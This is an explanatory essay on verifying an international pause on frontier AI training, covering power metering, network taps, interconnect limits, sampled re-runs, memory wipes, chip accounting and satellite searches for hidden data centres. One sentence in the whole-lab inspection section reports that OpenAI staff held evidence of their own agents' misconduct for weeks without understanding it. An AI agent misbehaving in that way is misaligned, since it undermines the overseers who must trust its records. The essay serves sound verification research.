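Power meters work well on sealed chips, because a chip that draws 700 watts at full load is easy to detect in a hall that should draw almost nothing. In a working hall, a meter can measure how busy the chips are but not what they are doing. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could identify training from power use if a state was trying to mislead them. They think it might be feasible if the inspectors had temporary access to the code and could record how much power known jobs use.

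Baker and colleagues would instead use the meters to compare the power B's chips draw with the power its declared jobs should take. If the jobs should take 9 megawatts and the chips draw 10, either B left something out of its declaration or its software is less efficient than the inspectors assumed. Before inspectors could tell which, researchers would still have to develop good estimates of how much power each job should take, and sensors and server enclosures that B couldn't tamper with.

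Network taps can preserve evidence for later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing a tap on every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. The tap sends A only fingerprints of the traffic, just as B would send only fingerprints of its activity logs. Months later, A can pick a period and require B to submit the original traffic from that period to a secure facility for checking.

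The design is meant for existing data centres with 100,000 chips or more. It makes it hard for B to take the results of hidden work out of the building, but doesn't directly stop the work. To do that, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* suggests adding taps to the cables between the chips.

### Limits on data passing between groups of chips

In a large training run, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and train it on different data. After each step, the groups must exchange their proposed changes to the weights. Copies that serve customers don't need to communicate with one another. Inspectors could therefore limit the data passing between groups so that inference continues but training becomes very slow.

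Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. At two bytes each, a group would send about 1.34 terabytes of changes per step and receive as much. With a step every 10 seconds, that is more than 260 gigabytes a second. For inference, a group of 72 chips that each produce 10,000 tokens a second needs

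72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 1.44 megabytes a second

so training needs almost 200,000 times as much.

They also tested the idea on two connected machines with two older NVIDIA chips each. In one comparison, training sent about 1 gigabyte a second between the machines and inference sent about 10 kilobytes. Limiting traffic between the machines to 1 megabyte a second kept the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. Text, image and video generation stayed below that limit, although image generation came close at around 700 kilobytes a second.

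Training methods that send less data between machines are the main threat to this approach. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried one, which cut the data sent from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Sending even that much would take 28 hours at the bandwidth limit, and they conclude that the limit still works against this method. The result is encouraging, but frontier developers use thousands of groups and much larger models, so it is weak evidence of how future training methods would perform at full scale.

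The test also depended on monitoring software that the data centre's owner would install, and A would have no reason to trust that software without further safeguards. Loading the model over the slow connection is another practical problem. A one-terabyte file would take more than 11 days at 1 megabyte a second, so inspectors would need a separate, supervised way to load approved models. The slow connection would also make the weights harder to steal, which gives B its own reason to accept the limit.

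A limit between groups does not prevent training within a group. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips. At the speed assumed above, such a group would need more than 60 years for a run of 10²⁶ operations, but it could fine-tune an existing model much sooner. Because post-training also consists largely of inference, inspectors would need to examine the chips' workload to rule it out.

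### Re-running a sample of the work

If B keeps records of its jobs, inspectors can repeat some of them and compare the results:

1. B divides its work into units, such as one answer to one customer, and records the model, the input, the output and the chips used.
2. B gives A fingerprints of the records.
3. A chooses units at random.
4. A secure computer in B's building runs the declared model on the declared input again.
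5. A learns only whether the output matches the record.

The arithmetic is the same as for sampling activity logs. If 1 percent of the units are false, the chance that 300 random checks find at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95 percent

A's chance of finding a false unit is almost the same whether B has a hundred thousand units or a hundred million. The calculation assumes that B fixed its records before it knew which units A would choose, that A was equally likely to choose any unit, and that the check always recognises a false one. If the check recognised only half of them, the chance would fall to 78 percent. The units should also take similar amounts of chip time, or 1 percent of the units could contain much more than 1 percent of the work. A still needs compute accounting to look for unexplained chip time from work that B left out of its records.

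Honest records also have to match reliably. If one honest unit in a thousand failed to match, 300 checks would produce at least one false alarm 26 percent of the time. Rounding makes false alarms more likely. Many programs calculate (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 as 0.6000000000000001 but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) as 0.6. A language model does billions of such additions, and their order can change with the chip, the software and the number of requests processed together. A small difference may then change which word the model produces.

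*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that inspectors can reproduce the output exactly for NVIDIA systems that avoid one class of operations. The owner must record certain details, such as how many requests the system processed together, but doesn't have to slow the system down. Inspectors can use identical chips or imitate the chips' rounding in software. Many undeclared changes to the hardware or software would alter the rounding and therefore the output, so comparing outputs can help inspectors detect them.

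An exact match proves that B ran the program it declared, but that program could be part of a training run. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, addresses this by limiting the size of each unit of computation. The paper argues that frontier training, unlike inference, can't be divided into small, separate jobs, even with algorithms designed to evade the check. It also argues that inspectors could verify the size limit without seeing confidential information.

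These figures, which are not from the paper, suggest how wide the gap is. A very long prompt of a million tokens takes up about 2 megabytes, while a modest training run on a trillion tokens needs a million times as much input. Dividing the run into steps wouldn't help B, because each step needs the weights from the previous one and the other numbers that training keeps for each weight. For a model with a trillion weights, this data takes up around 10 terabytes, or 5 million times the size of the prompt. B would therefore far exceed the permitted data flow if it tried to pass off frontier training as inference. The margin is smaller for fine-tuning that changes only a few of the weights, and the paper's claim is limited to frontier training.

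Rivals would also have to agree on a computer for the re-runs, and B would be unlikely to put its model on a machine that A controlled. To avoid needing chips that both sides trust, Cankaya proposes repeating the work on powerful but untrusted hardware, while small, simple computers trusted by one side or the other compare the results and control what leaves the room. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove cryptographically that a calculation is correct without revealing its contents, could replace the re-runs if they become practical.

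Engineers are testing parts of this approach. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the British firm's pilot, which combines taps and re-running on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, has fitted racks of H100 servers with verification equipment for a government-funded team to attack. The team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes.

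### Wiping memory

A training run has to store its changing weights somewhere. If inspectors could regularly erase a machine's memory and then let B reload only approved models, hidden training would lose its progress.

Proving that B erased everything is difficult. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a method in which A sends B's machine a starting number, and the machine uses it to calculate enough values to fill its memory. A then asks for the values at random locations and allows too little time to recalculate them. If the machine answers correctly in time, it must have stored the values, which leaves no room for anything else.

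Amodo Design first tested wiping on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, where it overwrote an attached disk and more than 1,900 of the computer's 2,000 megabytes of memory. It then measured the necessary calculations on a server with H200 chips. It scaled those results to estimate that wiping one tray of a newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes without the disks and over 24 hours with them, but it has not reported timing such a wipe. It had already corrected an earlier set of results that omitted part of the security requirement.

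A 43-minute wipe every day would take up about 3 percent of B's chip time, which is tolerable. A 24-hour wipe every day would leave no time for work, so a workable system would probably have to keep the disks outside the wiped machines. Some memory will also remain unwiped because the machine needs it to run. Amodo Design expects to reduce this to less than a gigabyte.

Wiping works best together with a limit on how fast chips can send out data. At 1 megabyte a second, a group of chips could send out only 86 gigabytes between daily wipes, less than a tenth of a one-terabyte model, and the next wipe would erase the rest.

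### Security features in chips

Some chips can already check their basic software when they start, then run a program in a protected area and sign a statement about that program with a secret key stored in the chip. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes such features as currently a patchwork. It proposes extending them to a whole data centre and adding tamper-evident security cameras that outsiders can access.

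A can put little trust in a signed statement if B has extracted the key or helped design the chip. B, in turn, worries that American chips might contain something useful to American intelligence. Baker and colleagues think this layer could eventually give the most precise results, but they list severe security problems and expect that owners may have to replace insecure chips.

*Beyond Training* (2026) considers a certificate that would link each output to its input, the model's weights and the protected area where the model ran, but no vendor sells one. Anthropic and Google sign some of their models' intermediate reasoning, but these signatures don't cover the whole process.

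A separate secure processor could sit next to existing chips, inside a case that disables the chip if someone opens it. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years. Those two years have passed, but the projects Amodo Design describes are still pilots and testbeds.

### Chips built only for inference

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a "hardwired pause" that could last ten years. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which restrict operations that training needs. Designers could also make these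 chips run only approved models.

In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen propose that owners phase out their old chips as the new ones become available. Governments would control a few critical supplies, such as the most advanced chip-making machines, which only the Dutch company ASML produces. Scientists might still use training-capable chips at special sites under international control. The three argue that a cheat would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to go well beyond current models.

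One kind of inference-only chip has a model's weights built into its circuits. Taalas designs such chips, and the chip maker AMD has agreed to buy the company. Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* reports doubts among analysts, mainly because a customer who wants another model has to buy another chip. This objection would matter less during a long pause, when new frontier models would no longer appear every few months.

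An inspector who finds a chip like this knows which model it runs without using fingerprints or re-running computations. But B couldn't retrain the model to correct a fault. Taalas can update a design by changing two layers of the chip, but only before the chip leaves the factory.

The proposal suits a ten-year pause much better than a six-month one. B would start the pause with its 40,000 training-capable chips, and inspectors would have to rely on the other methods until B had replaced those chips.

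| Method | What it can show | What it misses | What else inspectors learn | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown under seal | Sealed chips do no work | Chips left running | Number and type of chips | Ready, given access |
| Counting and cameras | Declared chips are still there | What they compute | Layout of the site | Ready, given access |
| Power measurement | Roughly how busy chips are | The kind of work | Patterns of demand | Meters exist; reading them is hard |
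| Network taps | B has not rewritten its traffic records | Hidden work whose results stay inside | Little, if data stay with B | Pilots |
| Data limits between groups | Groups can't efficiently train one model together | Training within a group | Traffic volumes | Tested on two machines |
| Re-running samples | Declared jobs match their records | Jobs left out of the records | Little, if the computer is secure | Pilots |
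| Memory wipes | Little or no hidden data remains | Areas the method can't overwrite | Memory size | Small trials; estimates for large systems |
| Chip security features | Which program ran | Compromised chips or keys | Program identity | Partly on sale; not proven against states |
| Inference-only chips | New chips can't train efficiently | Existing chips | Chip design | Some chips exist; the pause is a proposal |

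### Inspectors inside the laboratory

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the United States and China could verify a slowdown without any of the unfinished devices. Each country would place inspectors inside the other's AI companies, which the article calls whole-lab inspection. The inspectors could read but not change internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could also question staff, examine equipment and use AI agents to search the records.

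With this much access, inspectors could judge what the work is for, which they can't do with a meter or a data limit. They could check whether the largest jobs were research on stronger models, or read a post-training dataset to see which skills it was meant to improve. This would help with the small training runs that are hard to rule out by the other methods.

The opposing view is that rivals will refuse this access until devices can protect their secrets, and that no such device is yet secure enough to withstand an attack by a state. AI Frontiers replies that the secrets already leak when employees change jobs and publish research, and that both governments can bribe insiders or break into networks. On this view, inspectors would learn little that a rival could not already steal.

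This reply is too optimistic. An inspector with permanent access to a company's code could see nearly all of its secrets, while a spy obtains only some of them, some of the time. Anthropic won't generally show the architecture of its models even to METR's six evaluators, who don't work for a rival government. The article also mentions poisoned training data and cyberattacks as ways to slow a country that refuses inspection. B would have to wonder whether A's inspectors were collecting information for such attacks.

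AI Frontiers points out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads on each other's bases for more than two decades. They could do this without learning how to build the warheads. The closest equivalent for AI is counting chips, which inspectors can do without access to any code.

The article's claim that people can make up for missing technology is better supported. Scher and Thiergart think most technical methods need years of work, but they say physical access can often replace them. A government could use whole-lab inspection on its own companies with far fewer objections. Lifland and colleagues suggest that a domestic pause could require companies to use all their compute for inference, and inspectors with access to job records could check this fairly easily.

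Even then, someone would have to read the records. OpenAI's staff had evidence of their agents' misconduct for weeks without understanding it, and they knew the systems better than any inspector would. AI agents could do much of the reading, but inspectors would have to be sure the records were complete and that the agents understood what they read.

### Checking limits on research

If the pause also covers research, inspectors have to look for forbidden research as well as forbidden training runs. Scher cites a finding that about half of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 required less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Researchers need many more chips to test whether an idea works at full scale, and larger groups of chips are easier to monitor.

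Scher's 28 mechanisms fall into four groups. Five of the mechanisms, such as public orders from leaders to comply, make violations less likely but aren't verification in the usual sense.

| Target | Number | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known suspects; intelligence to find unknown ones; interviews; search warrants and inspections; orders from leaders; lie detection; sting operations |
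| Declared organisations | 12 | AI review of code; resident auditors; monitoring of work devices; checks on chip design tools; checks on chip factories; signed statements by several employees; registration of research plans; review before publication; education of researchers; records on request; tests for unexplained gains; controlled workplaces |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training methods; monitoring of inference content; review of training data; monitoring for forbidden experiments; restriction to approved models |
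| Spread of capabilities | 3 | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research; preventing its spread; protecting algorithms and data |

Several of these measures have long precedents. The American nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors a right to visit any site at short notice, but no country has invoked it. A similar right in an AI agreement might therefore be less useful in practice than it appears.

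Scher favours automated review for declared organisations. An AI system would read a company's code and research records and report only possible violations, so human inspectors would not see the rest. They would still have to verify that the system received all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

Inspectors can also test a model for improvements that B can't explain. A higher score would justify an investigation, but it wouldn't prove a violation, because scores can rise without training.

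Reviewing the training that the agreement still allows would make hidden research less useful. Suppose B discovers a better training method at a secret site. It would want to use the method on its large declared clusters, where inspectors would notice something new in the code.

If AI models come to do most of the research, inspectors will have to pay more attention to inference. They could use software to search prompts and outputs for forbidden research, as AI companies already do for other kinds of misuse. But research takes relatively few chips, so these searches give strong assurance only if inspectors monitor almost all chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world.

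## How can undeclared chips and training runs be found?

Inspecting B's three declared data centres would not reveal a fourth. To find one, A can compare the number of AI chips that factories have made with the number it can locate, or search for buildings that could hold them. Either method has a good chance of finding a large site but a poor chance of finding a small one.

### Counting the world's chips

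Chip accounting is a sum, much like the one nuclear inspectors use for uranium:

unexplained remainder = chips made − chips located − losses

A few companies could supply most of the figures on how many chips have been made. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, so inspectors could check TSMC's output against those three companies' memory sales. A would need B's records to count chips from B's own factories.

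Inspectors would locate the chips by following sales records from designers such as Nvidia and Huawei to the companies that run the chips, and would then count the chips on site. Data-centre owners would report how many chips had failed or been scrapped. Inspectors would want to see those chips too, since an owner could report a working chip as failed or scrapped.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, has used public information to look for the owners of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. According to figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, it traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. But Epoch often doesn't know where a chip is even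 when it knows who owns it. It has matched only 15 percent of all these chips to particular sites, partly because it looked only for large sites.

A scheme that follows each new chip from the factory can't recover the history of chips sold before it began, which weakens the count. Smuggling also weakens it, because the seller's records end with a buyer who no longer has the chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate that smugglers had brought chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about 3 percent of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. An earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) put the median for 2024 alone at about 140,000 chips.

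Comparing a company's chip imports with the chips found at its sites can reveal a gap, as in the unproven case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, a difference of about 50,000. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of these reached China. American authorities have also hidden location trackers in selected shipments that they suspected were bound for China, according to Fortune (2025). The trackers can show where a shipment went, but only if investigators suspected it beforehand.

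Chips that are missing from American records may appear in Chinese ones. Epoch notes that selling these chips inside China is legal, so buyers have less reason to hide them from their own government. Under an agreement, B could declare its smuggled chips if A promised not to punish anyone for them.

Inspectors may locate a chip without knowing who is using it. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China gets around export controls by using chips abroad through cloud services. A verifier would therefore need the cloud companies' customer records as well as the chip count.

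### What a remainder of 1.5 percent could do

Suppose, for illustration, that the world has 10 million chips of the H100 class and inspectors can't account for 1.5 percent of them, or 150,000. If someone had all of these and ran them for 90 days at 40 percent of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, they would perform

150,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 90 × 86,400 = 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is close to Epoch's estimate for the training of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Frontier runs have probably grown since then, but developers seldom publish the figures. The real stock of chips is about twice that in the example. If each of the 20.2 million chips is about as powerful as an H100, 1.5 percent of them could perform 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time.

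The remainder is the most chips a secret project could have. The true number is probably much lower, because clerical errors or unreported scrapping will explain some of the missing chips, and the others may have many different owners. But if B did have all 150,000, it would have almost four times as many secret chips as declared ones. By comparison, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has the computing power of 199,000 H100s.

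The figure of 1.5 percent comes from Plan A, the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* where the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the plan, the group estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, using customer records and the visibility of large data centres. Accounts of the plan sometimes mistake this estimate for a target. The group also calculates that a country hiding the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from those chips. This is consistent with the worked example, because training one model of Grok 4's size is a much smaller task than overtaking the rest of the world.

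The estimate looks optimistic for China. Astral Codex Ten applies it both to all existing chips and to China's chips alone. If smuggled chips are a third of China's compute, its total is about 2 million H100-equivalents, and 1.5 percent of that is 30,000. For the estimate to hold, the governments would have to trace at least 95 percent of the 660,000 smuggled chips, even if they found every other chip in the country. They could probably do this with the Chinese government's full cooperation, but A can't assume that B will cooperate fully.

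### Searching for buildings

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so large sites need large cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and fits on 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A small building with a row of cooling towers in a satellite image is therefore worth a closer look, and an infrared image may show whether the equipment is giving off heat.

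Koopmanschap and Barten take their main estimate of detection from a program by Joshua Clymer that searches satellite images for data centres. The program recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

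Electricity records show which customers use large, steady amounts of power. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, and one survey estimates that there are 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. The verifying state also needs the cooperation of the other state's utilities, and a state that wants to hide a site can keep the site's consumption out of their records.

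If A finds a suspicious building and can meter its power supply, it may be able to tell whether the chips inside are being used for training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for identifying training by the rhythm of its repeated steps. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs that operators did not try to hide, and wrongly flagged 1 percent of declared inference. The meter must take at least two readings a second.

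They also tested eight ways of hiding a run. The most effective one escaped detection in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87 percent of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In small training experiments, hiding a run this way took 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same result. Scher and Thiergart had doubts about power measurement in 2024. These figures are much more encouraging, but nobody has yet shown that the method works as well in a real data centre whose owner is hostile.

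Intelligence agencies can look for messages about a secret project or for people who have gone to work on it. Intercepting a site's internet traffic is less useful, because most of a training run's traffic stays inside the building. Sensors for vibration, sound or electromagnetic signals can help confirm an underground site, but someone has to place them nearby.

A whistleblower can reveal a site even if it looks like an ordinary office. Small sites are again harder to expose, because they employ fewer people who might talk. No comparable figure exists for how often whistleblowers would expose a secret data centre. Epoch faced a similar problem when estimating chip smuggling. It assumed that journalists and investigators had discovered about a quarter of the diverted chips, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent.

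A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a building that B hasn't declared. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such inspections. A still has to know which building to name, so their usefulness depends on how well A can search for undeclared sites beforehand.

There is even less evidence about how long detection would take. Koopmanschap and Barten give no estimate of the delay, and Epoch mentions a long gap between an official hold on one company's shipments and the public indictment. In the smuggling cases, investigators could still reconstruct earlier shipments after a smuggler was caught. That helps with chip accounting, but it may come too late for A if B's breakout has already lasted longer than the response window.

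### How independent sources combine

The value of several sources depends on how A uses them. Suppose A is looking for one hidden site among 10,000 ordinary buildings. The chance of flagging the site is 50 percent for satellite images, 40 percent for electricity records and 30 percent for supplier data, and each source also wrongly flags 5 percent of the ordinary buildings. These numbers are invented. If the sources are independent, the chance that at least one flags the site is

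1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 79 percent

but A would also have about 1,430 innocent buildings to investigate. If it investigated only buildings flagged by at least two sources, there would be about 73 innocent ones, but its chance of including the hidden site would fall to 35 percent. A could use analysts and further images to examine the longer list, and save its challenge inspections for buildings on the shorter one.

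The calculation is too favourable if one precaution defeats several sources at once. Someone who disguises a data centre as a factory, for example, may also make its cooling equipment and electricity contract look like a factory's. A verifier would do better to combine physical evidence with evidence from people or sales records, which the disguise doesn't affect. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images for a similar reason, as an independent check on public lists of data centres, which vary in accuracy.

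Epoch estimated smuggling in two ways and combined the results. The median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents based on evidence of chips leaving legitimate suppliers, and 700,000 based on evidence from sellers in China. The rough agreement is reassuring, but the estimates are not fully independent because some of the same smugglers appear in both sets of cases. Epoch averaged them as if they were independent, which is partly why the combined range is narrower.

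Estimates for a single site need the same care. 404 Media quotes Epoch's warning that a site's real cooling capacity can be twice or half the estimate from Epoch's model. For Omaha, Epoch also used regulatory filings and information about which chips were available. A could use such estimates to decide where to send inspectors, but they are too rough to show whether B has hidden 10,000 chips inside a declared site of 40,000.

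### The size below which enforcement may fail

In *How to Catch a GPU*, published in July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an agreement into three problems:

- Stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules.
- Making sure that new chips go only to monitored sites.
- Finding existing chips that are hidden.

They think governments could control monitored chips even if the technical checks failed, because inspectors could have the whole site switched off. Governments could control new chips by tracking every one from the factory or, as a last resort, by halting production. Both methods would remain workable if a dangerous training run needed fewer chips. Hidden chips would become much harder to find, so they expect enforcement to fail there first.

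They estimate that sites smaller than about 10,000 H100-equivalents could go undetected even if nobody is actively hiding them. They can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 if someone is actively concealing them, although they consider the upper end difficult to hide. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on Clymer's program alone, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

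Of the eight proposals compared, four set limits on computation: a plan for a global "pause button", the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The others, including Scher and Thiergart's proposal and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), focus on how to verify an agreement and don't specify limits.

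The last column of the table shows how many H100s could reach the banned amount of training in a year, given the assumptions of the worked example. It is not from Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Proposal | Banned above | Licensed or monitored above | H100s needed to reach the ban in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause button | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | 800 |
| Draft treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for post-training | 10²² FLOP, or 16 H100s | 80 |
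| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP, or 10¹⁹ FLOP a second | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁷ FLOP a second | 80,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP, or 10²⁰ FLOP a second | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ FLOP a second | 80,000 |

A could probably find a site of 80,000 chips unless B had gone to great lengths to hide it, because a site that large is well above the size at which detection starts to fail. Sites of 80 or 800 chips are far below that size, so the limits in the draft treaty and the pause-button plan depend almost entirely on tracing chips through sales records and declarations. The draft treaty combines this tracing with a long list of search methods. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the pause-button plan and *Keep the Future Human* contain no method for finding hidden sites.

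In *Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of the paper, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a pause seems enforceable as long as a dangerous run needs more than about 10,000 H100s. This is reasonable for a run that has to happen quickly in one place. But a cheater could use fewer chips for longer. For example, 5,000 H100s would reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws, in about 19 months. A verifier therefore also has to consider how long the pause will last.

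### Why the minimum size falls with time

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a model of a given ability. Suppose a dangerous run needs 100,000 H100s today and that number falls by two-thirds each year. The run would need about 33,000 after one year, 11,000 after two and 3,700 after three. Satellites could probably detect it at the start of the pause, but in the third year it would become too small for them to detect reliably.

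Newer chips also do more computing per unit of power. At Omaha, Epoch expects computing power to grow from 199,000 to 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028, while the power for the computers grows only from 237 to 395 megawatts. At those ratios, a 10-megawatt site would go from about 8,400 H100-equivalents to 22,900. Even if satellites could still find every site above 10 megawatts, the sites they missed could have almost three times as much computing power as before.

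Training can also take place at several small sites connected by a network. Epoch warns that many data centres below 100 megawatts could together provide significant compute. However, Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest decentralised run so far reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, even with specialised AI chips. It also cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. No government could recruit that many devices in secret. But a state with ten hidden data centres of its own would face fewer obstacles than volunteers with scattered machines, so the record of decentralised training may understate what B could do.

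In a discussion of Plan A, one critic argued that restricting large data centres would fail if researchers were still free to discover and share an algorithm that needed only modest hardware. Another participant replied that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing, which would make such a discovery less likely under the restrictions. Defenders of the plan also pointed out that it includes measures to slow algorithmic progress. If the critic is right, A can't rely on chip searches for long unless the pause also restricts research.

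Some opponents of Plan A consider any worldwide register of AI chips a form of mass surveillance. Astral Codex Ten compares the plan to the American rules for addictive medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register and admit inspectors. An H100 costs about $40,000, so the register would not include ordinary laptops. This answers the objection well as long as frontier training needs specialised chips. If consumer hardware became sufficient, one of Plan A's suggestions is to limit how much of it companies can make, which would affect many more people.

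### A finished model on a few chips

The ministry's 64 chips would draw about 64 kilowatts, similar to what millions of businesses use, and would fit in less than one container. Their cooling equipment would look like the packaged air conditioners on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. So A would have almost no chance of finding the site from the outside.

Some training could also happen there. Under the assumptions of the worked example, 64 H100s could perform 10²³ FLOP, the draft treaty's limit for post-training, in about 45 days. If the ministry only ran its finished model, there would be no training run to detect. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* left the detection of unauthorised deployment to future work. It suggested that chips might one day need licences that let them recognise forbidden programs, but this would not help with chips that B already has.

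Even if A learned of the 64 chips, perhaps from a purchase record, it would not know which model they were running. The ministry might have bought them legally for weather forecasting and loaded the model later. A could learn more from an official who had worked with the system than from the chip count.

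## In what order should disclosure, inspection, pause and talks come?

A may never find the ministry's 64 chips, so it has to decide how much to give up without knowing about them. If A stops training before B has declared anything, A takes on all the risk of not knowing what B has. If A waits for a complete declaration, both sides keep training, and the declaration starts to go out of date as soon as B signs it.

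### Four sequences

Pausing first and talking later takes the least preparation, since two leaders could announce a pause in an afternoon. But A would already need to know what B means by "training", how far behind B is, and how to tell if B kept training. If A later discovered a hidden system, the two sides would have no agreed way to deal with it. B could truthfully reply that it had promised only to stop training and that the ministry's model was finished last year. A would then have to overlook the system or end the pause, and either could wreck talks that had barely started.

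If disclosure comes first, each side mainly needs to know its own systems, which developers can manage with a few weeks to search their records. If a hidden system turns up at this stage, A learns before giving up any training that B's declaration was wrong. But developers who expect a pause to follow have a strong incentive to finish as many training runs as they can. The side that discloses first may also get nothing in return. Exchanging model fingerprints simultaneously would solve that problem, but developers would still rush to finish their training runs.

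In a short mutual standstill, both sides stop training on the same day for a fixed period and negotiate during it. A needs to be fairly confident that B couldn't gain a decisive lead within the period, even by cheating, but doesn't need a full list of B's systems on the first day. If a hidden system turns up, A can let the standstill expire without proving that B broke a promise. The main danger is that the sides extend it out of habit, without asking whether they still know enough for it to be safe.

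The sides could also agree on inspection before they agree on any limit. They would settle who may enter which buildings and practise at a few sites while training continued. This order requires the least knowledge of the other side, although each has to know which of its own secrets it can't expose. If inspectors found an undeclared model, B could add it to the list without admitting to a violation, because no limit would be in force yet. But negotiators can argue about access for years, as they did over nuclear tests, and a company like Anthropic could finish several new models in that time.

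An agreement can combine these sequences, much as the 2013 interim deal with Iran settled limits and inspections together. The most promising order is to agree on access to commercial sites first, exchange declarations on the day a standstill begins, and negotiate lasting limits during the standstill. Talks on access could start at once because they don't require anyone to stop training.

### Where the main proposals fit

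Amodei's September essay puts inspection first, at least within one country. He calls embedded evaluators the key step for making any commitment to pacing verifiable. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He adds that the steps don't have to follow strictly in that order.

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, the co-founder would start small with China, first seeking a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement might follow. He thinks a full global pause is unlikely because it would be so hard to verify.

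The proposed AI speed limit is modeled on SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. Aditya Sinha objects in *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (The New Indian Express) that satellites could count missiles, but nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside. Inspectors inside a laboratory can estimate that rate, as METR did at Anthropic, but a speed limit would be hard to enforce with an estimate as rough as METR's.

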